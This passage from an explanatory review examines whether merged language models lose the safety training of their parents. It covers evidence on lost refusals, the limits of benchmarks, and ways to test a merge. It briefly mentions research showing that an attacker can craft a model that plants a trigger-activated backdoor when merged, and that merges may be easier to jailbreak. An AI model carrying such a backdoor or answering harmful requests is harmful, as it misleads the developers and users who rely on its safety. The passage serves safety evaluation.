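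ToxiGen may make this drop look steeper than it is. Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pure base model up to an equal blend, which suggests that these models gave the same answer to almost every question. The test also doesn't measure refusals.

The argument also relies on the base model already being public, but a merge could be more useful to someone with bad intentions. A base model is hard to direct. A merge that follows instructions well but has lost some of its safety training has a combination of properties that neither parent has, so it could be more dangerous than the base model even if their safety scores were identical.

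We can't infer such a floor for searched recipes, because many of them mix several fine-tuned models and use the raw base model only as the starting point for computing task vectors. The least safe parent doesn't set a floor either, since Hammoud and colleagues' three-parent merges were less safe than their least safe parent. The bound given earlier on the loss of an averaged model doesn't help, because it requires both parents to be near a low point of the loss, and a model without safety training is far from a low point for refusing harmful requests.

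Searched mixing weights can also sum to more than 1, but the study tested safety only up to 0.9. In its capability tests, raising the weight on the instruction-tuned model's changes from 1.1 to 2.0 reduced the instruction-following score from 75.4% to 10.3% and the score on hard maths problems from 55.1% to 0.6%. Akiba and colleagues' best merge worked well with weights summing to nearly 2, but those weights were spread over three parents. Neither result shows what happens to refusals when weights sum to more than 1.

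### Unsafe behaviour that no parent shows

Song and Zheng warn in their survey that merged models may show "emergent unsafe behaviors not present in constituent models", but they give no example and cite no study. They then suggest that merges may be easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests), and for this they cite the work on SafeMERGE. That method repairs a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning, which is a different problem from new behaviour in a merge.

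The warning is plausible, and the maths results show that a merge can give answers that none of its parents gave. The closest evidence on safety is that some merges answer harmful prompts more often than any parent does. But every parent in those experiments already answered some harmful prompts, so the merges may just be doing more often what their parents already did. A harmful request that all the parents reliably refuse and the merge reliably answers would be much stronger evidence, but none of the studies discussed here reports one.

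Finding such examples would take some care because the judge can flag safe answers. At the false-alarm rate measured for Llama Guard 2 (7.9%), it would flag about 137 of 1,733 safe answers. Someone would need to read the flagged answers and repeat each request in slightly different words to see whether the merge answers it consistently.

Besides these accidental effects, Song and Zheng describe research showing that an attacker can craft a model that inserts a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) when someone merges it.

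### Using the parents' safety tests

Testing the parents before a merge is still worthwhile, because it can identify a parent that rarely refuses and show whether there are any refusals for the merge to inherit. Comparing the parents' answers to the same questions can also give some warning that the merge will lose accuracy. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, Gilestro found a rank correlation of 0.45 between how often the parents disagreed and how much accuracy the merge lost. The distance between the parents' weights did not predict this loss. A developer could make the same comparison with harmful prompts, although nobody has checked whether it predicts lost refusals.

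A search may build a thousand merges from the same parents, and the parents' test results can't be used to distinguish between them. Hammoud and colleagues' evolved TIES merges of Llama and OpenBioLLM gave safe answers to between 79.8% and 97.3% of harmful prompts, depending on how the team ran the search. Only testing the chosen merge could show where in that range it fell.

That test should include prompts that every parent refuses, because a developer would otherwise assume the merge refuses them too. If the merge refuses all of 300 such prompts drawn at random, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 1% (3 divided by 300, the usual 95% upper limit when a test finds no failures). This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of harm, or to prompts designed to get around refusals.
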